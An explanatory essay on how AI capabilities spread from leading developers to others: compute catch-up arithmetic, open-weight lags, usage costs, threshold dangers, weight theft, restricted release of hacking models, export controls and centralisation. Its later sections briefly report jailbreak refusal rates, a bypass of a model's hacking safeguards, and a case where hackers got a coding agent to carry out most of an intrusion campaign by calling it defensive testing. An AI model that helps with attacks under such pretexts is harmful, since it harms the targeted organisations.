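Suppose an AI model can write working software once its performance passes a certain level, and that a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual each spend a constant amount on training. As training becomes more efficient, the large developer passes that level first, then the company, then the individual. All three then have models that can write software, but by that time the large developer has a much better model and will also be the first to reach the next ability. It may have a temporary monopoly on each new ability.

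Smaller developers catch up when useful performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost no accuracy. Cheaper training still lets more developers reach that level (the access effect), but it no longer improves the leader's models (the performance effect). Even then, the leader may keep its customers if it has used its early profits to build economies of scale or has tied its model into products that people already use.

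### How long a smaller developer waits

Suppose the leader spends R times as much as a follower, and compute efficiency grows by a factor of g each year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = R:

t = ln R / ln g

A common estimate of g comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They assume that algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year and chips by 1.4, which together make 3.92. The ImageNet example gives nearly the same rate, since a 200-fold fall in cost over four years is a factor of about 3.8 a year. The wait in years depends on g as follows:

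| Follower's budget, compared with the leader's | Chips alone improve (g = 1.4) | Chips and algorithms improve (g = 3.92) | Faster progress (g = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 6.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| A hundredth | 13.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| A thousandth | 20.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the budget gap, so each further tenfold gap adds the same number of years. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget waits only three times as long as one with a tenth. But the leader will have advanced by then and may also have raised its budget.

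### A gap that widens and then closes

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the leader's growing budget will eventually buy it very little. They measure performance by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in a piece of text, so a lower loss is better. For a model trained with C calculations, they use the formula:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much computation is used, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much computation removes about 30 percent of the loss above 1.7.

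Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ calculations. The first term of the formula is then 0.85, so both have a loss of 2.55. One of them spends $1,000 on every later model too. Its effective computation still grows by a factor of 3.92 a year because chips and algorithms improve. The other also multiplies its budget by 3.57 a year, so its effective computation grows by a factor of 14. After t years:

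gap in loss = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's loss | Loss on a fixed budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.26 | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 1.92 | 2.12 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.70 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

The leader pulls ahead at first, then gets so close to the floor that it has little left to gain while the other developer keeps improving. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the date of the peak:

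peak = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The starting budget doesn't appear in this equation, so for any budget, the peak comes 3.3 years after that budget was enough to train the best model. A budget of $1,000 was enough in about 2017.

The last row of the table is impossible, since the leader would be spending roughly the output of the whole world economy. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap hardly changes if the leader's budget stops growing after five years, because by then extra money buys so little.

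However, the developer on a fixed budget falls further behind the leader when the gap is measured in time. It needs 1.93 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one, so it reaches the leader's year-five level in about year ten and the leader's year-ten level in about year nineteen. The gap narrows only when measured in loss, because later levels hardly differ, and the argument depends on whether such small differences matter.

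Small gaps between models may matter a lot. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need to be 95 percent confident which of two models predicts better. The observer can see the probability that each model gave to every token, and needs about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and 30 in year ten. They take the increase as a sign of convergence, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two. The formula also implies that a developer still spending what GPT-4's training run cost in 2023 would trail the leader by only about 0.03 in mid-2026. Customers were then paying billions of dollars a month for the leading models, which suggests they valued differences of about that size.

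### Assumptions behind the convergence

The result depends most on the assumption that everybody benefits from better algorithms. If the leader kept all its algorithmic progress to itself and the other developer gained only from better chips, the gap would peak at 0.55 after nearly six years and still be 0.49 in year ten.

The timing of the peak also depends on how quickly returns diminish. An older estimate puts the exponent at 0.057 instead of 0.155, which moves the peak from about three years to between nine and ten.

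The floor exists because the theory is about predicting a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models on artificial data and with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion holds for these methods, because a model can then learn skills that its human text doesn't contain. This is a serious limit, since most of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has used these methods.

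Finally, the theory depends on loss tracking how well a model does what people want. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the relation between loss and exam scores, and found that the gap in scores also grows and then closes. But when a task required several correct answers in a row, the leader kept its advantage for longer.

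### Measures with and without a ceiling

The longer a task is, the more a small difference in reliability matters. Suppose a task consists of many steps and fails if any step fails. If each step has a chance ε of failing, the longest task that a model completes half the time has n steps, where:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε)

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right can complete tasks of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right can complete tasks of 693. If both then make a tenth as many errors, the gap in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, but the gap in task length grows from 624 steps to more than 6,000.

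*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of example to correct the earlier conclusion. All three researchers who wrote *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* also worked on this paper. It proves that on any *bounded* measure, meaning one with a ceiling, the gap between a developer with a growing budget and one with a fixed budget eventually closes, because both approach the same ceiling. On an *unbounded* measure, the gap can last forever.

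Whether it does depends on how quickly the measure rises with computation. Write the amount of computation as a one followed by zeros. With the growth rates above, the leader adds about 1.15 zeros a year and the other developer 0.59, so in the long run the leader has about 1.93 times as many. Now take a measure that rises by one point each time the number of zeros doubles, which mathematicians call log log C. On this measure the gap settles at about 0.95 points and stays there. If a measure rises more slowly than log log C, the gap closes, and if it rises faster, the gap keeps widening. (The proof assumes that the measure rises fairly smoothly.)

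That is extremely slow, since going from 10²⁵ calculations to 10⁵⁰ adds only one point. Most unbounded measures of AI rise much faster, so the leader keeps its advantage on them.

The research organisation METR uses one such measure. It reports the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assumed that this length doubles every seven months for the leader, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, and that a developer on a fixed budget moves along the same path at 55 percent of the speed. Their assumptions give:

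| | Leader, year 5 | Fixed budget, year 5 | Leader, year 10 | Fixed budget, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a one-hour task | 96% | 69% | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| Length of task completed half the time | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

By year ten, someone with one-hour tasks would barely notice which model they were using, but only one model could take on a project that takes a person seven years. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and recent progress has been faster than a doubling every seven months.

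Both rows describe the same models, so the right measure depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and mainly cares that each piece is correct, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible and will keep paying for the best model.

### Contests

A model's advantage can also depend on its opponent. Chess programs may be able to keep improving for a very long time, but one running on a cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion, so the gap between programs has closed when measured by win rate against people.

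The gap between cheap programs and the best ones has not closed when they play each other. Researchers often model a player's chance of winning as its strength divided by the two players' combined strength. Suppose, ignoring draws, that a human champion has a strength of 1, a cheap program 99 and the best program 9,999. The cheap program beats the champion in 99 percent of games and the best program in 99.99 percent, but the best program also beats the cheap one in 99 percent of games.

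Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to dominate wherever a model's value comes from beating somebody else. Their examples include lawsuits, competition for people's attention, and financial trading, where a tiny speed advantage can earn a profit. Fogelson and colleagues add contracts that go to whichever model scores highest. Even if all the scores converge on the same ceiling, the leader is always slightly ahead and so wins the contract.

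That last case assumes the buyer can detect a tiny difference. If the test is noisy, two nearly equal models will each win about half the time. Some contests also have a limit, because a player can't improve on perfect play. Leaders should therefore keep their advantage longest in open-ended contests, such as attacking and defending computer networks, where each side looks for situations the other hasn't prepared for.

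### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are a test of the access effect because most of their developers have less money than the leaders. These developers once needed more than a year to match a leading model. Ihle (2025), in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, found that Meta's Llama-3-405B was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 on a set of machine-learning tasks, more than a year after GPT-4's release.

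The lag of open-weight models has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with three months in Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025. The gap on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities grew from about 7 points to 8. These differences are too small to show whether open-weight models are falling behind.

Other tests give longer lags. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months in computer hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so the shortest estimates may understate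 the lag somewhat.

A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reported in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, a model four months behind can complete tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's. The difference is 20 minutes when the leader can complete one-hour tasks, but 33 hours when it can complete 100-hour tasks.

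Better algorithms alone can't explain how quickly open-weight developers catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. It estimates about eleven times as many for OpenAI's GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵, but labels that figure speculative. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, a developer should need about 2.4 years to make up the difference that way. Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-5's 150.

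Perhaps algorithms are improving faster than the usual estimate, or OpenAI used its computation less efficiently than it could have. More likely, followers also learn from the leaders by training on their models' answers, hiring their staff or seeing which approaches work. Pilz and colleagues' theory leaves this out because it assumes that actors have only the abilities of models they train themselves.

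The lag is also weak evidence about developers on a fixed budget. The convergence theory predicts that these developers fall further behind in time every year. The open-weight leaders have not, but companies such as Z.ai have large research budgets. Their success shows that perhaps a dozen companies can stay within a year of the frontier, but it is not evidence that a university department can do the same.

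Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence on cheaper models. Among models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, the gap to the best score on a harder version of MMLU had shrunk sharply by 2025. Among models of a fixed small size, the gap seemed constant or growing, though the data were sparse. The first finding is weaker than it looks, because the gap on an exam marked out of 100 has to shrink once the best models approach full marks.

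Small users have gained more ability to run AI models than to train them. According to Epoch AI, by August 2025 models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from at most a year earlier.

### What it costs to use a model

Most people will never train a model, so their access depends on the price of running one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined test results with the prices companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year, though the programming data were too sparse to rule out no fall at all.

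Some of this fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the study looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can offer them. It then divided the fall in their prices by the improvement in chips. The remaining fall, about a factor of three a year, was attributed to better algorithms.

That is close to the 2.8 that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson had assumed for training, and to a rate of about 2.5 for image recognition that Pilz and colleagues cite. But the agreement may be partly luck, because the three figures measure different things, and earlier estimates of the fall in the price of using language models ranged from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 1,000 a year. The rate may also differ between large and small developers. Fogelson and colleagues cite research which found that many algorithmic improvements save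 a larger share of computation in larger models. A small developer would then gain less than a factor of 2.8 a year and wait longer than the formula predicts.

While the price of reaching a given score fell, the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The best models had become larger and worked through more intermediate steps before answering. If the price of each token falls to a tenth but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, the better answer costs ten times as much.

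A user with a fixed budget for each question gets better answers every year but may still be unable to afford the best ones. On the science test, scores improved only about half as fast when the study held price constant. Holding price constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming, and no difference among the seven models that had set records on the science test, though seven models are too few to be conclusive.

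These results weaken another part of the convergence argument. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* predicted that users would catch up even faster than developers would. A user who can run a model ten times as large gets the benefit of about a hundred times as much training computation, so as prices fall, a user with a fixed budget should soon be able to run the best model. But this calculation covers only models that answer immediately. If the best answers need ever more computation, only a few customers may be able to afford to use a company's best model fully, even if the company sells it to everybody.

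### Dangerous abilities that need only a threshold

Some harmful uses require a certain level of ability and gain little from more. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include reproducing a known software vulnerability, automating a campaign of fraudulent emails, and guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon. Such a threshold is a bounded measure, so convergence applies. If the leader can pass it today, many others will eventually pass it too, however far ahead the leader is by then.

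The formula for the wait gives rough estimates. If the first model to pass the threshold costs $1 billion to train and training efficiency grows by a factor of 3.92 a year, a group with $1 million could train an equivalent model about five years later, and a person with $10,000 a little over eight years later. If another company publishes the weights of a comparable model, everybody can have it within months, assuming lags like those measured in 2026.

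A hacker, for example, may then need little money. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The developers had published the fixes, which revealed the flaws in older versions, but had not yet sent them to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim.

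Pilz and colleagues suggest preparing for a dangerous ability before it spreads. Developers could test their best models for such abilities, warn governments, and use those models for defence, for instance to find and repair vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. The Firefox case shows a limit to this plan. The defenders had already found and repaired the flaws, so faster updates would have helped them more than a better model.

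In biology the defender may have no such remedy. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design. Society would then have to rely on controlling other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA.

There may also be no time to prepare if a dangerous ability never needed a large training budget. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ calculations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A specialised program trained with that much computation could help someone design a biological weapon, and small laboratories would have been able to train it from the start.

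Other dangers have no threshold, because attackers can keep hitting more targets, moving faster and adapting better to an active defender. The leading developers then keep their advantage, which protects the public if they are defending it but increases the danger if they, or somebody who has stolen their models, are the attackers.

Falling costs also make it harder to identify dangerous models by the size of their training runs. The European Union gives special attention to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, a model that needs 10²⁵ calculations to train today will need a tenth as many in a little over two years. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5, was already below the European threshold.

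## Secrecy, copying and state control in AI

Chinese developers of open-weight models have stayed within months of the American leaders while using much less computation. The leaders' remaining advantage will be harder to keep if it consists of secret methods than if it consists of chips, because a rival can learn a method from one former employee but has to buy chips or build an industry that makes them.

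### Secret methods and compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected the training compute of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

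Here y is the model's score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing, and C is the number of calculations in training. The period term captures improvements that all developers shared. The developer term captures how much better one company's models do than other companies' models trained with the same compute, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left side, which would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent.

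Dividing a developer's term by 0.79 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would match the effect of its methods. Compared with small developers' methods, Microsoft's were equivalent to using about 60 times as much compute, and DeepSeek's to using about 2.3 times as much.

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain two changes. The best score rose from 30.2 percent (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6 percent (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), while the compute that a major developer needed to score at least 15 percent fell by a factor of 50.

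| Contribution to the change in ln(y / (1 − y)) | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone could account for the whole improvement at the frontier, while a company's own methods mostly helped it make small models cheaply.

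The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate and looks too high, because it is about 200 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would still contribute about 2.1 of the 2.5 points, assuming the equation is otherwise right. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute remained the main cause.

The developer terms are less reliable. OpenAI's term is equivalent to using about ten times the compute, but its margin of error is so wide that the true advantage could be zero. The terms also include advantages other than secret methods, such as better data or learning from a larger model. The study left out reasoning models, which now lead the field.

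These results are compatible with Kimi K2.5 nearly matching GPT-5 on an estimated eleventh of the compute. Even among one company's models from the same period, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much from their compute as the least efficient tenth. Good methods or luck can therefore make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but probably not a thousandfold one. Compute also helps a company find good methods, since most of its research compute goes to experiments and other work rather than final training runs.

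### What developers disclose

Developers have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they publish 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, close to its level in 2023. Companies revealed least about their training data, training compute, and how people use their models.

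The index added companies and changed its criteria between editions, so the averages give only a rough measure of the decline. Still, some companies clearly withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Developers can publish a model's weights without publishing how they made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, scored an average of 30. IBM, which is not a frontier leader, scored 95, which suggests that companies with less to lose from imitation find it easier to be open.

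### How AI leaves its maker

Published research has spread some of the most valuable methods in AI. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

Staff who change employers take knowledge that papers leave out. A researcher who remembers which expensive experiments failed can save a new employer from repeating them. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The economist Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that such contracts elsewhere in the United States keep tacit knowledge from spreading.

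A company can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. This passes on some of the original's ability at much lower cost. The original developer can forbid it, watch for suspicious accounts and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but it still has to show customers the answers it sells.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights, through release or theft, has the whole model. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states.

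A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Hackers took about 25 times as much data from the Pentagon, yet China still needed years of engineering to build its stealth fighter. Stolen weights, by contrast, are a finished product and work at once. They already contain everything the model learned, so the thief doesn't need to know how to train one.

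Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the model itself and can copy it at will, whereas someone who steals a bomb design must still obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build the bomb.

A thief who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, its open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. That many chips cost a few million dollars, which a criminal gang might be able to afford.

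Having a copy of a model also doesn't enable someone to make the next one. Theft and open release therefore spread the power to operate AI much more than the power to make it, and a copied frontier model may be out of date within months.

### Restricted release

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can choose who uses each of the model's abilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

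Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra first to selected organisations, and that paying customers and software developers would get access within days. But OpenAI limited its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and would later extend this to approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden hacking requests. In tests that tried to trick it into helping, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses more when OpenAI considers an account risky, and monitoring software can stop a task partway through. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that Daybreak members must prove their identity, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and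 make legal declarations.

Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red, and customers can do much more in Red. Only Red customers can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse less. In an internal test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent, while Sol completed 1.5 percent for ordinary customers and 2 percent for Blue customers. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* announced a stronger specialised model, which also went first to a limited number of Red customers.

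OpenAI has finer control than the United States had when it degraded the public GPS signal for everyone at once, because OpenAI can refuse a single account or request. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so the company also has a commercial interest in who gets access.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The 2 percent figure supports their complaint. But in July 2026 the best closed models were still much better at hacking than Kimi K3. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 never gained full control of a program in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's code engine. The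 best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times. Restricting the strongest models therefore still denies attackers better hacking tools, but only until open-weight models catch up.

A developer can also give the wrong customer access. In 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. They got the model to help by presenting the attacks as defensive testing, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. These figures come from Anthropic, and nobody has independently verified how successful the campaign was.

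### The chip supply chain

Open-weight models and restricted ones run on much the same chips, and few companies can make them:

| Step | Main companies | Governments with a direct hold |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, with Google and others designing their own | United States |
| Making the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML | Netherlands, and the United States through American parts |
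| Manufacturing the chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making the fast memory that AI chips need | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Frey put Nvidia's share of the specialised processors used for training at about 92 percent in 2025. ASML is the only company that sells the machines that print the smallest circuits, which makes it an even tighter chokepoint than Nvidia.

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It can also restrict many foreign products that contain or depend on American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further, issuing rules that divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies would get chips with few restrictions, most other countries would face limits, and countries under arms embargoes would get almost none. The Trump administration withdrew these rules in May 2025,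 before most of them took effect.

The controls have probably widened the American lead in compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. American developers also spend more than Chinese ones, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused. The controls have not kept capable models out of China, because Chinese developers can make up for part of the shortage with better methods.

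The controls also give Washington influence over countries it doesn't regard as rivals. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework agreement on a five-gigawatt AI campus.

Export controls don't disable chips a buyer already has, and they can't recall published weights or research. Chinese companies can rent some chips in foreign data centres, and smugglers bring in others. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. China also makes its own AI chips with older equipment. American policy has been inconsistent too. Also in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

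### What governments can compel

In June 2026 the US government extended its control from chips to the use of finished models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on June 12, requiring a licence before any foreigner could use the company's Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Reportedly, this was because someone had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Companies in allied countries lost a tool in the middle of their work and had no contractual remedy. Anthropic restored international access to Fable on July 1 with tighter safeguards.

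Legal commentators considered this the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to a running model. The power comes from a 2018 law, so the government can use it again.

Other American arrangements are voluntary or unclear. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that outside experts would test their models before release, but there was no penalty for breaking the promise. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for government review before release. Asked about Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told Fortune (2026) that the company had done its "standard testing process" with the government, but he declined to describe it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials could have stopped the launch.

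Since August 2023, China has required any company offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. The state also has informal power. Frey argues that licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable conglomerates, while more innovative companies without strong connections, such as DeepSeek, remain vulnerable. Chinese developers currently choose to publish the weights of many of their models, but Beijing could forbid them to publish the weights of future models.

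The European Union has strong legal powers over a technology it mostly imports. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess serious risks, report incidents and protect their weights. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and it can require them to withdraw a model from the European market. The EU can use these powers to keep a model out, but it can't use them to make an American company or the US government supply one.

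### How much a country can do for itself

Countries that worry about losing access could try to build their own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski's August 2026 paper, published without peer review, concludes that very few could train frontier models. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all of the fifty top-ranked models.

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which already has about 550,000. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one international index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

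Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store copies of open-weight models and buy enough chips to run them for essential services. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A foreign government could still cut off new chips and new models, but not those the country already has. The copies need to be made in advance because access could later be restricted. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Such limits might force a foreign hosting service to close, but a country could still run a copy in its own data centre.

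The case against independent training is very strong for small countries but weaker for the European Union. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, about as much as Anthropic had raised from investors by the end of 2026. Its harder problems are finding experienced researchers, supplying enough electricity and importing chips. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo to avoid depending on GPS. But people can still find their location with a satellite system from twenty years ago, whereas a frontier model needs replacing almost every year.

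The claim that whoever produces frontier AI controls it is also too strong. Moonshot made Kimi K3, but it can't switch off other people's copies. The claim fits closed models, but the events of June 2026 show that the developer's government may have final control over those.

### AI and nuclear technology

People who want international control of AI often take nuclear technology as their model. The two compare as follows:

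| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | Billions of dollars for a reactor or an early weapons programme, though centrifuges can cost much less | Billions of dollars a year to compete at the frontier, but only a few million to run a large open model |
| Scarce input | Fissile material, which governments own or supervise | Advanced chips, which companies sell to thousands of customers |
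| Visibility | Reactors are easy to find, and centrifuge plants are harder | Large training centres are easy to find, and a few dozen chips are not |
| Copying | A stolen design is useless without fissile material | Copied weights work at once on suitable chips |
| Civilian demand | Mainly electricity, from a few large buyers | Almost every industry, and the public |
| Danger | Obvious since 1945 | Varies with the model and its use, and experts disagree about the worst cases |

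Belfield argued that AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion, would also be hard to hide from the electricity company because it needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts.

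He proposed allowing only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI to import advanced chips. Such an agreement could constrain anyone who needs a new cluster of that size, but would have little effect on a group with 64 chips and a downloaded model.

Civilian demand makes AI chips harder to police than fissile material. Highly enriched uranium has so few peaceful uses that an inspector can treat an unexplained stock as suspicious. The same AI chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, and the data centre looks the same from outside in either case. Chipmakers also earn far more from selling widely than any uranium supplier could.

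The compute for training a new frontier model is the closest parallel to fissile material, since nobody can get it by copying a file. The parallel ends once the model is trained, because the developer can publish the weights for everyone to have and still keep the model, unlike a state that gives away one of its bombs.

### Central decisions with widely held models

Even if everybody had the same AI, it could lead to fewer people making decisions. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never run an economy well, because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can record local knowledge that once existed only in people's heads and can process far more information than a human planner.

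Their model compares a company whose head office owns its assets with one whose N local managers each own their own. While only the managers have the local knowledge, it is better for them to own the assets. Once AI can transfer that knowledge, central ownership is more efficient if:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more productive investment becomes when head office coordinates the assets, K is the number of assets it can oversee, and α is the share of the value that a manager could achieve alone. Suppose a chain has ten cafés and α is 0.2. Then λ must exceed 6.2 if head office can oversee only two cafés, but only 1.24 if AI lets it oversee all ten.

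Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, tried something similar in the 1980s. Software at its headquarters set when each shop mixed dough, what it baked and when it handed out free samples, and managers carried out the plan. Retailing also became more concentrated between 1977 and 2007, as the share of American retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to about a third. But cheap imports, motorways and large suburban shops also helped the chains, so this is weak evidence about the effect of information technology. None of the evidence comes from modern AI.

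Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument doesn't depend on who controls the AI models. If every café chain ran its own copy of a free model, no developer could cut any of them off, but each head office could still take decisions away from its café managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge, however, that local control could become more efficient if AI gave those managers head office's knowledge. Laws may also require a human decision, or customers may insist on one, as with judges and pilots.

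Frey thinks central control works best for standardised tasks and badly for discovering new ones. Soviet planners put a man in space, but their computer industry, run centrally from the city of Zelenograd, fell behind Silicon Valley, where many companies tried different ideas. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decisions to do better during rapid change. AI is therefore more likely to centralise how a cookie chain is run than how new drugs are discovered.
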